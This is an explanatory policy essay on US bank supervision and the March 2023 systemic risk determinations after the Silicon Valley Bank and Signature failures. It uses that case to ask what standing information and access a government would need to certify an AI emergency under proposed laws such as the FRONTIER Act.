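# Continuous bank supervision and fast emergency decisions: what governments would need to know about AI developers in advance

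## What is a rapid crisis determination, and what is bank supervision?

In US law, a determination is a formal finding by officials that the facts satisfy the conditions for using an emergency power. Officials made two over a weekend in March 2023, after Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed. They found that handling either failure in the ordinary way would endanger the wider financial system, and the government then protected every depositor at both banks.

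Bank supervision is the continuing oversight of individual banks by officials who have access to a bank's internal information and discretion over what to examine. It is slower than a crisis determination, and the public sees little of it. Supervisors had watched both banks, and many similar ones, for years before that weekend. The decision may have been quick because this earlier work had already supplied much of the knowledge it required. If so, this matters for artificial intelligence (AI) too, because members of Congress have proposed powers to stop a dangerous AI system at short notice. A government with such a power might need to know a good deal about the companies that build these systems before an emergency begins.

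### The systemic risk exception

The March 2023 decision used a power called the systemic risk exception. It lets the government protect a failed bank's uninsured depositors when the cheapest way of handling the failure would seriously harm the economy or financial stability.

The exception is to a rule that binds the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), an independent agency that insures bank deposits up to a standard limit of $250,000. When a bank fails, the FDIC takes control of it as receiver, in place of ordinary bankruptcy, and most often sells its deposits and some or all of its assets to another bank. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026) recounts that regulators frequently let troubled banks stay open during the banking crisis of the 1980s, and that in many cases the eventual losses grew. Congress responded in 1991 with the least-cost rule, which requires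 the FDIC to handle a failed bank in whichever way costs its insurance fund least and forbids it to protect uninsured depositors if doing so would add to the fund's losses. A company with $2 million in a failed bank can count on $250,000 and gets the rest back only as far as the rule allows.

Section 1823 of title 12 of the U.S. Code lifts that rule for a bank in FDIC receivership if officials make two findings:

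- Following the least-cost rule "would have serious adverse effects on economic conditions or financial stability".
- Other action by the FDIC would avoid or mitigate those effects.

Both findings are forecasts. The first compares what would happen under the ordinary rule with what would happen without it, and nobody can observe both. The statute also sets no numerical thresholds for either finding, such as a minimum bank size, a number of other banks that must be at risk, or a probability that officials must reach.

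The law is strict about who must agree. The FDIC's board of directors has to recommend the step in writing, by a vote of at least two-thirds of its members. Under U.S. Congress' *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025), that board has five members, including the Comptroller of the Currency, who heads a separate bank supervisor, and the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. A full board needs four votes. The Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, must also recommend the step in writing by a two-thirds vote. The Treasury Secretary then makes the determination in consultation with the President. Another provision of the U.S. Code, *Systemic risk determination*, requires similar votes before the government puts other kinds of financial company into receivership.

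The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the roles of the three institutions in its review of the March 2023 decision, *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025). The FDIC insures deposits, winds up failed banks, and supervises state-chartered banks that have not joined the Federal Reserve System. The Federal Reserve sets monetary policy, supervises state-chartered member banks and the holding companies that own banks, and lends to banks in trouble when nobody else will. The Treasury has a broad responsibility for the economy and the financial system. By law, then, two supervising agencies consider the question before the Treasury secretary decides. Before the 2023 failures, the Federal Reserve had been the main federal supervisor of Silicon Valley Bank and the FDIC had been that of Signature, so each agency knew its bank but also had its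 own record to defend.

Most of the other safeguards apply after the determination. The FDIC must recover any loss through a special charge on the banking industry. The Treasury Secretary must document the determination and notify the banking committees of Congress within three days, and GAO must review it. A 2026 amendment, summarized by the Congressional Research Service, also requires a failed bank's regulator to report to Congress on how it supervised the bank.

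### Why officials have only a weekend

A bank lends or invests most of its deposits and keeps only part available for immediate withdrawal. This works as long as depositors do not all want their money at the same time. Once they doubt the bank, those who withdraw early get paid in full and those who wait may not, so each has a reason to hurry, even if the bank was sound before the doubts began. Deposit insurance removes that reason for anyone whose balance is under the insured limit. Depositors above the limit still have it, and if uninsured depositors lose money at one bank, those at similar banks will worry about their own deposits.

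State supervisors closed Silicon Valley Bank on a Friday and Signature Bank that Sunday. Most branches and markets close over the weekend, which gives officials a short pause. They have to say by Monday morning which depositors the government will protect, because withdrawals start again then whether or not officials have finished their analysis. If they wait, they are in effect choosing to let the ordinary rule apply.

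According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress wrote the law to give officials broad, discretionary powers because systemic risk is unpredictable and moves fast, and officials need to be able to act before a crisis gets out of hand. The drawback, the Service says, is that officials may have "itchy trigger fingers" and step in before anyone has shown the need. It notes that in 2023 other banks might have withstood the withdrawals on their own.

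Officials can decide quickly because they already know a lot. They can also decide quickly because the legal standard is general, only a few people make the judgment, and review comes later. Either could explain a decision made in two days, and the speed of a finding is not evidence that it was correct. GAO concluded that the government's actions likely helped prevent further instability, but it could not establish what would have happened without them.

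### Supervision and regulation

Bank supervision is different from regulation, though people often use the two words interchangeably. In *Evolving Bank Supervision*, a speech to European supervisors, Michael Hsu, then Acting Comptroller of the Currency, defined regulation as adopting and enforcing rules, and supervision as promoting safe and sound practice at particular banks (Hsu, 2024). For example, setting a speed limit is regulation, while getting people to drive safely is supervision. Hsu also quoted the historians Peter Conti-Brown and Sean Vanatta, who contrast the public, highly choreographed making of rules with the "mostly secret process" of managing the risks that the financial system creates.

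A regulator can write a rule for a whole industry without having visited any firm in it, but a supervisor has to know the individual firm. Hsu called supervision a "ground game", meaning that officials form their own view of a bank's strengths and weaknesses through continual examinations, monitoring and conversations, any one of which may matter little. Experienced staff carry much of that view in their heads. According to Hsu, an examiner at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency may need more than five years to earn a commission, and the examiners in charge of its large banks have spent an average of 29 years at the agency.

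It is harder to say how much supervision achieves. Hsu credited it in part for the fact that banks kept running through the CrowdStrike failure of 2024, when a faulty software update disrupted airlines and other businesses, and also for the banking system's escape from the cryptocurrency collapse of 2022. Both claims are plausible, but Hsu was speaking as the head of a supervisory agency, and the speech offers no comparison with similar banks that were unsupervised. Hsu also acknowledged that the public hears about supervision only when a bank fails. Because most supervisory findings are confidential as well, outsiders who judge supervision by its public record will see mainly its failures, and defenders can always cite successes that nobody can check.

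### Two claims, and two kinds of readiness

The idea that supervision makes fast emergency decisions possible contains two claims, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

The first claim, a historical one, is that when US officials reached quick findings in bank crises, they relied on knowledge already built up through examiners, regular financial reports and stress tests. (A stress test calculates a bank's losses and remaining capital in a specified bad scenario.) The claim would be weaker if officials had learned the decisive facts during the crisis itself, or if they had acted just as fast when they knew very little.

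The second claim, the transfer claim, is that a government would need the same sort of preparation to certify an AI emergency within days. This could be false even if the historical claim is true. Banking has agreed measures of many of the things that go wrong in it, such as deposits, losses and capital. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal with no named author, says that AI has no common yardstick for telling when a model has become dangerous. The proposal would nevertheless place teams of federal examiners inside the leading AI companies, modeled on federal oversight of major financial institutions and nuclear power plants. It argues for this mainly as prevention, on the grounds that by the time of an incident it is too late to avert the harm. The transfer claim is narrower and concerns what officials could establish, and how soon, once something already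 looked wrong.

"Preparation" also covers two things. Standing information is the filed reports, old examination findings and test results that a government holds before a crisis begins. Standing access is the legal right, staff and working contacts that let it get new answers from a firm within hours. The March 2023 weekend involved both. GAO found that Treasury staff consulted Call Reports, the quarterly financial reports that every insured bank files. These described the banks as of 31 December 2022, so by 10 March their figures were 69 days old. Meanwhile, FDIC examiners were in frequent contact with banks that looked exposed, and collected current figures on their securities, liquid assets and uninsured deposits.

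A government can have standing information about a firm without standing access to it, and vice versa. An agency with thorough files but no right to ask questions will know only what the firm was like last quarter. An agency with broad legal powers but no background knowledge may reach the firm's chief engineer within the hour and not know what to ask or whether the answer is complete. When conditions change quickly, old reports become less useful and a practised way of asking new questions becomes more useful. Evidence that supervisors had outdated data in a crisis therefore weakens the case for standing information but may not weaken the case for standing access. The distinction also affects what a government would ask of AI companies, because a duty to file regular reports is a different burden from a duty to have people ready to answer questions.

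### What an AI emergency certification would be

An AI emergency certification would be the same kind of determination as the one in the systemic risk exception, but about an AI system or its developer. Named officials would apply a written legal test and find that a system posed a danger serious and imminent enough to justify an emergency power, such as an order to suspend it.

No US statute yet provides for a rapid crisis determination. Officials might be able to act against a developer under general powers written for other purposes, but those powers are not a dedicated procedure with its own test and decision-makers. Representative Lori Trahan, in remarks reproduced in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*, complained that no federal agency has clear authority to step in when something goes wrong with the most powerful systems. The executive order of 2 June 2026 did not create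 that authority, because the government review of new models it set up is voluntary, as *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) explains. Several proposals would go further. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026). The SAFE AI Act, so far only an outline, promises "targeted emergency authority" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). On 23 November 2026, the trade site Bureau of AI reported in *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* that no such shutdown proposal had become law, and pointed out that a phrase like "serious and immediate danger" leaves open what evidence would meet it.

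The most developed draft is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026 that its backers have since revised. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. Section 8 of the July text, which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan published as *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model on a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk". The office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes this as a present or impending risk that a model will materially contribute, in one of several listed ways, to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage in a single incident.

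This finding is harder to make than the one in the bank procedure, and fewer people make it. No board has to vote, and the Commerce Secretary must consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but does not need that official's agreement. Bank officials act after a bank has failed, so they only have to predict how far the damage will spread, while the Secretary might also have to predict the first disaster. The order would also apply to a company that is still operating and has strong reasons to fight it. The company could demand an expedited hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order.

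The bill provides for speed in two ways. First, the Secretary could issue a provisional order, lasting up to 45 days, on a preliminary determination and without any technical assessment. This is faster because it lowers the standard of proof. Second, the largest developers would have to retain licensed outside assessors with continuing access to their records. An assessor who concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. This second mechanism relies on the assessor having already studied the company.

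## What did officials know when they declared a systemic risk in March 2023?

The Treasury Secretary approved the two determinations at 5:56 p.m. on Sunday, 12 March 2023. By then officials knew, mostly from reports filed weeks earlier, which kinds of bank were vulnerable to a run. They also knew from two days of contact with banks that depositors were already leaving several. They did not know how many more banks would fail if the government did nothing.

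### From 8 March to 13 March

On Wednesday, 8 March, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2.25 billion in new capital. Its depositors were unusually likely to panic. Venture-backed companies held more than half of the deposits, they and their investors formed a close network, and about 94 percent of the money was uninsured at the end of 2022, according to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*. *Systemic Risk Exception Recommendation* (Ryan Tetrick, 2023), a memorandum that FDIC staff wrote for their board that weekend, put the uninsured share at 88 percent. The memorandum also records two events that made matters worse. Silvergate, another California bank, had lost 68 percent of its deposits in late 2022 and announced on the same Wednesday that it would liquidate itself. Silicon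 Valley Bank's clients also withdrew money faster after its chief executive urged them to "stay calm".

On Thursday, depositors withdrew more than $40 billion from Silicon Valley Bank. That evening and early on Friday, the bank told its supervisors that it expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more that day. Together, the two sums were about 85 percent of the bank's deposits, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its April 2023 review. California's bank regulator closed the bank on Friday morning, so the $100 billion remained a forecast. For comparison, depositors withdrew about $19 billion from Washington Mutual over 16 days when it failed in 2008.

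GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2023) reports that the Federal Reserve warned the FDIC on Thursday evening that the bank might fail. The heads of the two agencies and the Treasury began to discuss informally whether a failure would have systemic consequences, but on Friday the FDIC still followed the least-cost rule. It moved the insured deposits to a new temporary bank, promised uninsured depositors an advance on whatever they would eventually recover, and listed 24 possible buyers.

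Meanwhile the run spread to First Republic, a San Francisco bank with $212 billion in assets, which lost about $25 billion in deposits on Friday, according to the transcript of the FDIC's *Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2023). In New York, depositors were withdrawing their money from Signature. Officials kept Fedwire, the system banks use to pay one another, open for four and a half extra hours so that Signature could complete billions of dollars in transfers, according to Axios' *Signature Bank had liquidity problems years before collapse, regulator says* (2023). Late that afternoon the Federal Reserve told the FDIC that Signature was overdrawn.

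Staff at the Federal Reserve and the FDIC started work on the systemic risk exception on Saturday. The Federal Reserve Board met at 1:30 p.m. on Sunday, under what its *Closed Board Meeting on March 12, 2023* (2023) calls expedited procedures, and approved its staff's recommendation. None of the bids for Silicon Valley Bank that came in that afternoon met the least-cost test. Two FDIC lawyers signed the FDIC's memorandum at 4:49 and 4:51 p.m., and its board met from 5:03 to 5:17. Two of the five directors were attending for the first time. No director asked a question, although the chairman said they had all been able to review the cases beforehand.

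Both boards voted unanimously. The Treasury had their written recommendations by 5:45, the Secretary acted eleven minutes later, and the agencies announced the decision at 6:15. New York's Department of Financial Services closed Signature the same day. On Monday both banks opened under FDIC control, with every deposit protected.

The meetings could be short because staff had already settled the substance. The FDIC and the Federal Reserve had exchanged drafts all weekend, and Treasury staff had been briefing the Secretary before the formal recommendations arrived. The two votes were less independent than the statute might suggest, since each agency's staff had seen and commented on the other's reasoning.

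### The six bases for the recommendation

In its 2025 review, GAO found that the agencies had relied on six predictions about what would happen if uninsured depositors at the two banks lost money. They expected that depositors would run on other banks, which would become short of cash and lend less. Companies that could not withdraw their deposits would miss payroll, investors would lose confidence in similar banks, and the wider economy would suffer.

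GAO lists the evidence for each basis but does not separate what officials already had from what they learned that weekend. The table separates the two, with some details from Tetrick.

| Basis | Held beforehand | Obtained from banks that weekend | Market, press or industry sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit outflows | Each bank's uninsured deposits at year-end; earlier research on how runs spread | Withdrawals, depositor behavior and liquidity at the largest banks and at regional banks; types of customer leaving | Press releases and other public reports |
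| Liquidity pressure | The industry's unrealized losses on securities, $620 billion at year-end | Updated figures for securities, liquid assets and uninsured deposits; banks' use of Federal Reserve loans | None listed |
| Reduced credit | Experience of earlier liquidity crises | Banks' shift to more expensive funding to replace lost deposits | None listed |
| Corporate disruption | The business customers that the failed banks served | Large withdrawals by companies at other regional banks | Companies' own accounts; news of missed payrolls |
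| Lost market confidence | Which banks had many uninsured deposits and large unrealized losses | None listed | Bank share prices, credit spreads and the cost of insuring against a bank's default |
| Wider economic harm | Economic theory; earlier cases of bank trouble | Changes in how banks were funding themselves | Investor confidence; disruption at companies |

Some entries fit their column only loosely. For example, the Federal Reserve knew which banks were borrowing from it because it was the lender, and would have known this without any examiners. The table draws on the agencies' own documents and their staff's later recollections. GAO stated in its 2023 report that it had not evaluated the agencies' analyses, so the table shows what officials say they used.

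Officials had the strongest evidence on deposit outflows and liquidity. Federal Reserve staff wrote that several sizable banks had faced or were facing "fatal runs" and could not meet each day's withdrawals. Tetrick said some banks had struggled on Friday because they did not have enough collateral to borrow what their depositors were demanding, and others because losses on their securities had weakened their capital so much that they were barred from borrowing.

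After a single working day, officials also had direct evidence that businesses were being disrupted. Several Silicon Valley Bank depositors had been unable to pay their staff. Payroll companies that used the bank had delayed wages at firms that banked elsewhere, and some companies had sold their claims to uninsured deposits for 90 cents on the dollar to raise cash for payroll.

Officials mostly inferred that credit would shrink and the wider economy would suffer. To predict that banks would lend less, they drew on earlier crises and on signs that funding was becoming more expensive. To predict harm to the economy, they combined economic theory with their earlier conclusions about funding, investors and companies. Tetrick warned of "a wave of bank failures" and wrote that an ordinary resolution would "almost surely" have major systemic effects, but did not estimate how many banks would fail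 or how far lending would fall. Probably no one could have produced a reliable estimate in a weekend. The determination therefore depended largely on whether runs were spreading, the question on which officials had the most new evidence.

### Ten-week-old reports and new answers

The Treasury's year-end Call Report figures were ten weeks old, but that hardly mattered for finding the banks most exposed to a run. Between 2018 and 2022, uninsured deposits were always at least 70 percent of Silicon Valley Bank's total assets and 63 percent of Signature's, while the median for similar banks stayed between 31 and 41 percent. Both banks would therefore have stood out in any year-end report from that period.

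Officials could not tell from the same reports whether a bank was in trouble on 10 March. The reports showed Silicon Valley Bank with about $175 billion in deposits, but it lost nearly a quarter of that in one day. The uninsured share of deposits could also change. Signature reported that about 90 percent of its deposits were uninsured at the end of 2022, but the FDIC later said the share was 67 percent when the bank failed, probably because uninsured depositors had left first.

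The Federal Reserve (2023) cited two facts in its letters to the Treasury Secretary to support its finding on each bank. One was "the large amount of uninsured deposits" at the bank concerned, which officials could have read in their files at any time in the previous five years. The other was "the substantial deposit runs occurring at other banks", which they had learned about since Friday. Large uninsured deposits had existed for years without causing an emergency, so they could not have justified the finding alone, but they gave officials a reason to expect that runs at other banks would continue.

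Officials learned of those runs through existing supervisory contacts. The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the FDIC's examiners questioned the banks they supervised. The FDIC's examiners passed what they learned to managers, who discussed it with the other two agencies. Treasury staff said the department learned from these three agencies that runs had begun at additional banks.

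March 2023 therefore supports a specific version of the historical claim. Information officials already held helped them decide which banks to worry about, and their existing access let them find out within the weekend what was happening at those banks. That access, rather than the earlier information, gave them the fact that turned a known weakness into an emergency.

Officials knew about Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses, but they did not foresee that these would cause an emergency in the second week of March, or that a bank could lose most of its deposits in two days. In mid-February 2023, the Federal Reserve Board received a briefing on how rising interest rates affected banks, which named Silicon Valley Bank as a large firm with "significant safety and soundness risks". The Federal Reserve later found that it had not specifically considered changes in depositors' behavior in its monitoring.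 The FDIC (2023) admitted in its review of Signature that the speed of the withdrawals had surprised regulators.

The stress tests that the law required did not help officials make this decision. Silicon Valley Bank was not due for its first supervisory stress test until 2024, and neither Tetrick nor GAO's account of the six bases mentions a stress test result for any bank. Federal Reserve staff did calculate losses in a severe scenario that weekend, but this was a new calculation to check whether an emergency lending program would be safe for taxpayers. This case therefore does not support the part of the historical claim that concerns stress tests.

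Large banks must also file resolution plans, which describe how the FDIC could wind them up. Silicon Valley Bank filed its first plan in December 2022, and the FDIC was still reviewing it when the bank failed. FDIC staff told GAO that the plan was not thorough. For example, it did not name potential buyers, and the FDIC drew up its own list on the day of the failure. Signature's first plan was not due until June 2023.

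### What officials could have done without supervisors

Much of the groundwork could be done without examiners. In testimony to the Senate banking committee, the economist Paul Kupiec (2023) argued that Silicon Valley Bank's precarious condition was obvious from its Call Reports. In his view, people could see without its stress test results that by early March the bank was probably insolvent at market prices and in danger of a run. Call Reports are public, so an outsider could have made the calculation, but only because the law requires banks to file the figures in a standard form.

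But Kupiec testified two months after the bank failed, when everyone knew which figures mattered. Before the failure, most professionals who followed the bank had either missed the weakness visible in its public data or thought it unimportant. On 1 March, 12 stock analysts rated Silicon Valley Bank a "buy", 11 a "hold" and one a "sell", according to the Federal Reserve, and the credit rating agencies' outlook was generally stable. Investors betting against the shares had been more skeptical since the spring of 2022.

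Officials would also have learned a good deal that weekend without any supervisory powers. Share prices and credit spreads are public, and companies that cannot pay their staff tend to complain publicly. Treasury staff learned how losses would affect companies largely from public filings and from meetings with asset managers, other market participants and the venture capital industry. But they depended on the supervising agencies for information about the runs at other banks. The Treasury is only a rough comparison, because its staff could ask supervisors and so had little reason to look for the same facts elsewhere.

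The Federal Reserve also got information through roles other than supervision. It lends to banks and runs the payment system they use. On Friday afternoon it warned that Signature was overdrawn, which a central bank can see in its own accounts. A government department with no such role would have had to learn this from Signature.

Banks in trouble may also volunteer information, and representatives of several banks that resembled the failed ones did contact the Treasury. But a bank at risk of failing has an incentive to sound healthy. *The NYSDFS Report on the Failure of Signature Bank*, from the newsletter bankregblog, quotes an example from New York's official review. On Saturday, Signature's executives insisted that they still had over $5 billion in securities available to borrow against. Officials were suspicious and kept asking for details, and at 10 p.m. the executives cut the figure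 to $900 million.

In February, examiners had already questioned how Signature reported the securities it had pledged to lenders, and the bank had to refile its year-end Call Report with a correction of several billion dollars. So officials had a specific reason to doubt the reassuring number that executives produced in March.

Officials could also check Signature's claim that it expected $6 billion in new deposits, because New York's Department of Financial Services also supervised the virtual currency company that was expected to provide $5 billion of it. The company told the Department that it was moving only about half of the $5 billion and that the money would not arrive before Tuesday. Over the weekend, the bank's forecast of withdrawals rose from $2 billion to $7.9 billion, according to CryptoSlate's *FDIC says Signature Bank failed due to mismanagement, risky crypto deposits*.

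This is the best evidence from the weekend that earlier supervision improved a decision, but that decision was whether to close Signature, which was separate from the systemic risk finding. The evidence also comes from reviews in which the regulators were explaining their own conduct, so their opinions of Signature's management are easier to dismiss than the bank's corrections to its own figures.

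Without supervisors, officials could probably still have made the legal finding. The statute sets no numerical threshold, and the failure of a large bank with roughly $150 billion in uninsured deposits, along with falling share prices and missed payrolls, might have persuaded them. But they would have had to guess about conditions inside other banks and would have found it harder to reject Signature's assurances. This one case is not enough to show that the finding depended on supervision.

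### Did the decision work?

GAO looked at financial indicators from before and after the announcement and judged that the decision likely helped. Banks outside the 25 largest lost deposits for about two weeks after 8 March, but the outflow slowed in the first week after the failures and then stabilized. Borrowing by these banks jumped in the week of the failures and had fallen much of the way back by the end of the month.

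However, the cost of insuring against default by regional banks kept rising until the end of March. Some measures also suggest that the shock was modest to begin with. Expected stock market volatility, for example, rose less than in several episodes in 2022. The smaller rise could mean that the government stopped a panic early or that the danger was smaller than officials feared.

The exception is hard to judge mainly because the government announced two measures at once. The other was the Federal Reserve's Bank Term Funding Program, which offered loans of up to a year to banks in generally sound condition. It accepted government-backed securities as collateral at face value, even if their market price had fallen, and the Treasury pledged $25 billion to cover possible losses. By 5 April banks had $79 billion of these loans outstanding.

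Both measures discouraged runs, but in different ways. The exception gave uninsured depositors at other banks reason to hope that the government would protect them too, although it legally covered only the two failed banks. The lending program let banks pay departing depositors without selling securities at a loss. Any calming effect on a typical regional bank could have come from either. Officials had also planned the two measures in parallel, so there was no time when only one was in force. GAO said their effects were impossible to separate, and staff at the FDIC and the Federal Reserve acknowledged that it was difficult to credit the improvement to the FDIC's actions.

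By mid-2024, the FDIC estimated that the two bank failures had cost it $22.4 billion, including $19.2 billion from protecting uninsured depositors.

First Republic's history is also inconclusive. The FDIC's board had approved the exception for it too, in case California's regulator closed it that Sunday, but it stayed open. According to the financial site Bankrate, it continued to lose deposits, more than $100 billion in all, until regulators put it into receivership after 28 April and sold its deposits to JPMorgan Chase. Officials may have overestimated how close First Republic was to failing on 12 March, or their two measures may have kept it open for another seven weeks.

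## How does supervision gather information before a crisis?

In March 2023 examiners could ask banks for current figures over a weekend, and the banks were used to answering. Supervisors develop this access and routine over years, through regular reports, examiner teams, comparisons between banks, stress tests and plans for a bank's failure. These sources help answer different questions in an emergency, and some are little help during a bank run.

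Supervisors need inside access because a bank's published accounts leave out much of what determines whether it will fail. The law professor Daniel Tarullo, in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, compares banks with polluting factories. Inspectors can measure a factory's emissions, but nobody can directly measure a bank's risk of failure. Regulators therefore set rules for things they can measure, such as capital, and supervisors look inside the bank for risks those rules miss. An investor can learn from a balance sheet how much a bank has lent against commercial property, but not how carefully it chose the borrowers or what the buildings are worth now.

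### The right to ask, and secrecy in return

The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 authorizes the Federal Reserve to examine companies that own banks and collect information from them. In practice, supervisory teams may request any report or data that a firm produces, according to Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues (2015) in *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions*. These economists worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises many of the largest US banks, and interviewed their supervisory colleagues in 2014. They aimed to describe the work and did not try to judge whether it was effective.

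A supervisor's right to ask for information is worth less if the only penalty for ignoring it is closing the bank. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which has supervised national banks since 1863, was in roughly that position for a long time. Tarullo explains that it could close a bank that broke the law, but that doing so over a modest breach would often have cut off credit that the economy needed. Congress authorized cease-and-desist orders in 1966 and civil fines in 1978. Supervisors can also delay a merger, and banks tend to fix problems more diligently while awaiting approval.

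Banks get secrecy in return. Supervisors do not publish a bank's rating or most of their findings, and the bank may not publish them either. Federal law also lets a bank give its supervisor a legally privileged document without losing the privilege against anyone else. A bank that admits a weakness to an examiner needs to be confident that its depositors will not hear about it. The agencies are still concerned about how such material is handled, and the OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) include a joint statement on highly sensitive information in examinations.

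It is hard to say how much less banks would disclose without these protections. They would still have to hand over anything an examiner specifically requested, so secrecy probably matters most for the information they volunteer.

### Examiner teams

Supervisors of small banks still rely mainly on a full examination, typically once a year, which describes the bank as it stood on one date. Each of the largest banks has a dedicated team of supervisors that monitors it all year.

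In 2014 the New York Fed's teams for the largest firms had 9 to 21 members, with an average of 13. About nine specialists in particular risks, such as bad loans or a shortage of cash, also covered each firm. Most team members had a counterpart inside the firm. The team leader dealt with the chief executive and the board, financial analysts dealt with the chief financial officer, and others dealt with the heads of the main businesses or the chief operating officer.

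Much of the work was reading and talking. Teams received internal reports daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly, and had access to the firms' own reporting systems. They were especially interested in reports written for senior managers and directors, which showed what those people knew when they made a decision. In meetings they asked questions such as "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" They often put the same question to several people, because inconsistent answers can be a sign of trouble. According to Eisenbach and colleagues, about 60 percent of staff time on the largest firms went to routine monitoring and other general work, and the rest to deeper projects and formal examinations.

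In an emergency, a team that supervises a bank continuously knows whom to call there and which internal report to ask for. It can also compare the bank's new answers with earlier ones, which is how officials came to doubt what Signature Bank's executives told them in March 2023.

The teams' main difficulty was that they received too much material to study all of it closely, so they mostly looked for changes. Someone reading this way can miss a weakness that has existed for years, such as Silicon Valley Bank's heavy reliance on uninsured deposits, which was not new in 2023.

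Examiners can do this work from outside the bank. New York Fed teams for the largest firms spent about 90 percent of their hours on site in the decade before 2014, but only about 55 percent in 2014. By then they could reach the firms' systems remotely, and their managers wanted them to share more with colleagues and to stay independent of the firms. To protect that independence, team members also had to move to another firm after at most five years. Since 2000, team leaders at the largest firms had stayed for an average of 2.3 years. So the long careers that Hsu described at the OCC do not mean that an examiner has known one bank for decades.

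Formal examinations are slower than monitoring. The Federal Reserve's *LISCC Program Operating Manual* (2025) sets out the procedure for the eight largest and most complex US banking groups. Examiners write a memo on the scope of the examination, send the bank a letter, carry out the examination, and agree on their conclusions internally. They have 60 days from the close of the examination to send the bank their findings. If something looks wrong, a smaller group of perhaps three to five examiners can do a narrower examination, which they may announce by email. Even this needs senior approval if it was not in the annual plan. In a bank run, officials would have to rely on monitoring and direct questions.

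Examiners also summarize their view of each bank in ratings, generally once a year. The best known is the CAMELS rating, which consists of confidential scores from 1 (best) to 5 for capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, plus an overall score. A poor rating can raise a bank's deposit insurance premiums and require it to get approval before changing its directors or senior managers. In an emergency, officials can use the ratings to quickly sort banks by how worried examiners already were. In May 2026 the agencies proposed focusing the ratings on material financial risks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Developments* (2026).

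### Reports that arrive on a schedule

The quarterly Call Report covers a bank's income, loans (including how many are overdue), securities at both book and market value, deposits, and capital. Larger companies that own banks file a similar quarterly report, the FR Y-9C, for the whole group, including the parts that are not banks. Both reports are mostly public, so investors and academics read them too.

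In an emergency, an analyst looking for other banks like the one in trouble can use banks' quarterly reports to rank the whole industry by uninsured deposits or by losses on securities, without contacting anyone. But banks generally have 30 days after the end of a quarter to file these reports, so the data are about one month old when they arrive and about four months old when the next report replaces them.

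Banking groups with at least $100 billion in assets also file the much more detailed FR Y-14. Its schedules cover retail loans, corporate loans and the borrowers' finances, trading positions, and the other financial firms to which the bank is most exposed. The groups file some parts monthly and others quarterly or annually. Federal Reserve staff use the data for stress tests and ordinary supervision. In a crisis, the data can help them estimate what a bank would lose if a particular borrower, industry or trading partner got into financial trouble.

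Providing this detail takes a lot of staff time. The Federal Reserve's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that 35 groups spend about 775,000 hours a year on the FR Y-14. That is about 22,000 hours per group, or the work of 11 full-time employees.

The form is also slow to change. In June 2024 the Federal Reserve proposed several revisions, including more detail on banks' lending to nonbank financial companies. It approved a modified package in May 2026. Apart from minor changes, the revisions first apply to figures for 31 December 2026, two and a half years after the proposal. Banks had asked for time to adapt and test their systems, which is reasonable, but examiners who want to know about a new risk sooner have to ask about it themselves.

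The most useful regular report for a bank run is the FR 2052a, which covers liquidity, a bank's ability to pay what it owes when it is due. According to the Federal Reserve's *FR 2052a Complex Institution Liquidity Monitoring Report*, it shows a bank's assets, debts and possible further obligations, grouped by when each falls due, with separate figures for each important company in the group. Supervisors learned in the 2008 crisis that a group may have plenty of cash in total but be unable to move it to the subsidiary that needs it. The report helps officials estimate how long a bank can keep paying and see whether the subsidiaries that need cash have it.

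The report covers banking groups with at least $100 billion in assets, or in US assets if the group is foreign. How often they file depends on their size and type of business:

- **Every business day:** the global systemically important US banks, whose failure could damage the world financial system, and other very large or internationally active groups. Some groups in the next tier also file daily, if they have at least $75 billion of short-term wholesale funding, which is money borrowed briefly from other financial firms and large investors.
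- **Every month:** the remaining groups.

The Federal Reserve's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) counts 18 daily filers and 23 monthly ones. It estimates that each daily report takes 221 hours of work, and that all the filers together spend just over a million hours a year on the form. The data are confidential. Analysts in the New York Fed's liquidity risk department study them and alert the team supervising a bank to changes worth asking about.

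During periods of stress, the Federal Reserve may temporarily require monthly filers to report more often. Officials would then have current data in a format they already know, instead of a report that is weeks old. However, a bank that has only filed monthly might find it hard to produce a reliable report overnight during a run.

### One question, many banks

A team that knows one bank well may not notice that other banks have the same problem. Supervisors therefore also conduct horizontal reviews, which study one issue at several banks together. Hsu traces their importance to the 2008 crisis, which showed that a single on-site team could not cope with the size and complexity of the largest banks. After the crisis, the agencies gave more influence to teams that specialize in a subject such as liquidity or cyber risk and compare how different banks handle it.

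The Federal Reserve runs horizontal reviews in two ways. Sometimes the same examiners visit each bank in turn, which works well when the activity is new and supervisors know little about it. Otherwise, a different team examines each bank but works from the same list of objectives, which it can adapt to that bank's risks. Either way, supervisors learn the range of normal practice and can see which banks fall outside it. The agencies also jointly review large loans that several banks share, so they judge the same loan consistently at each bank.

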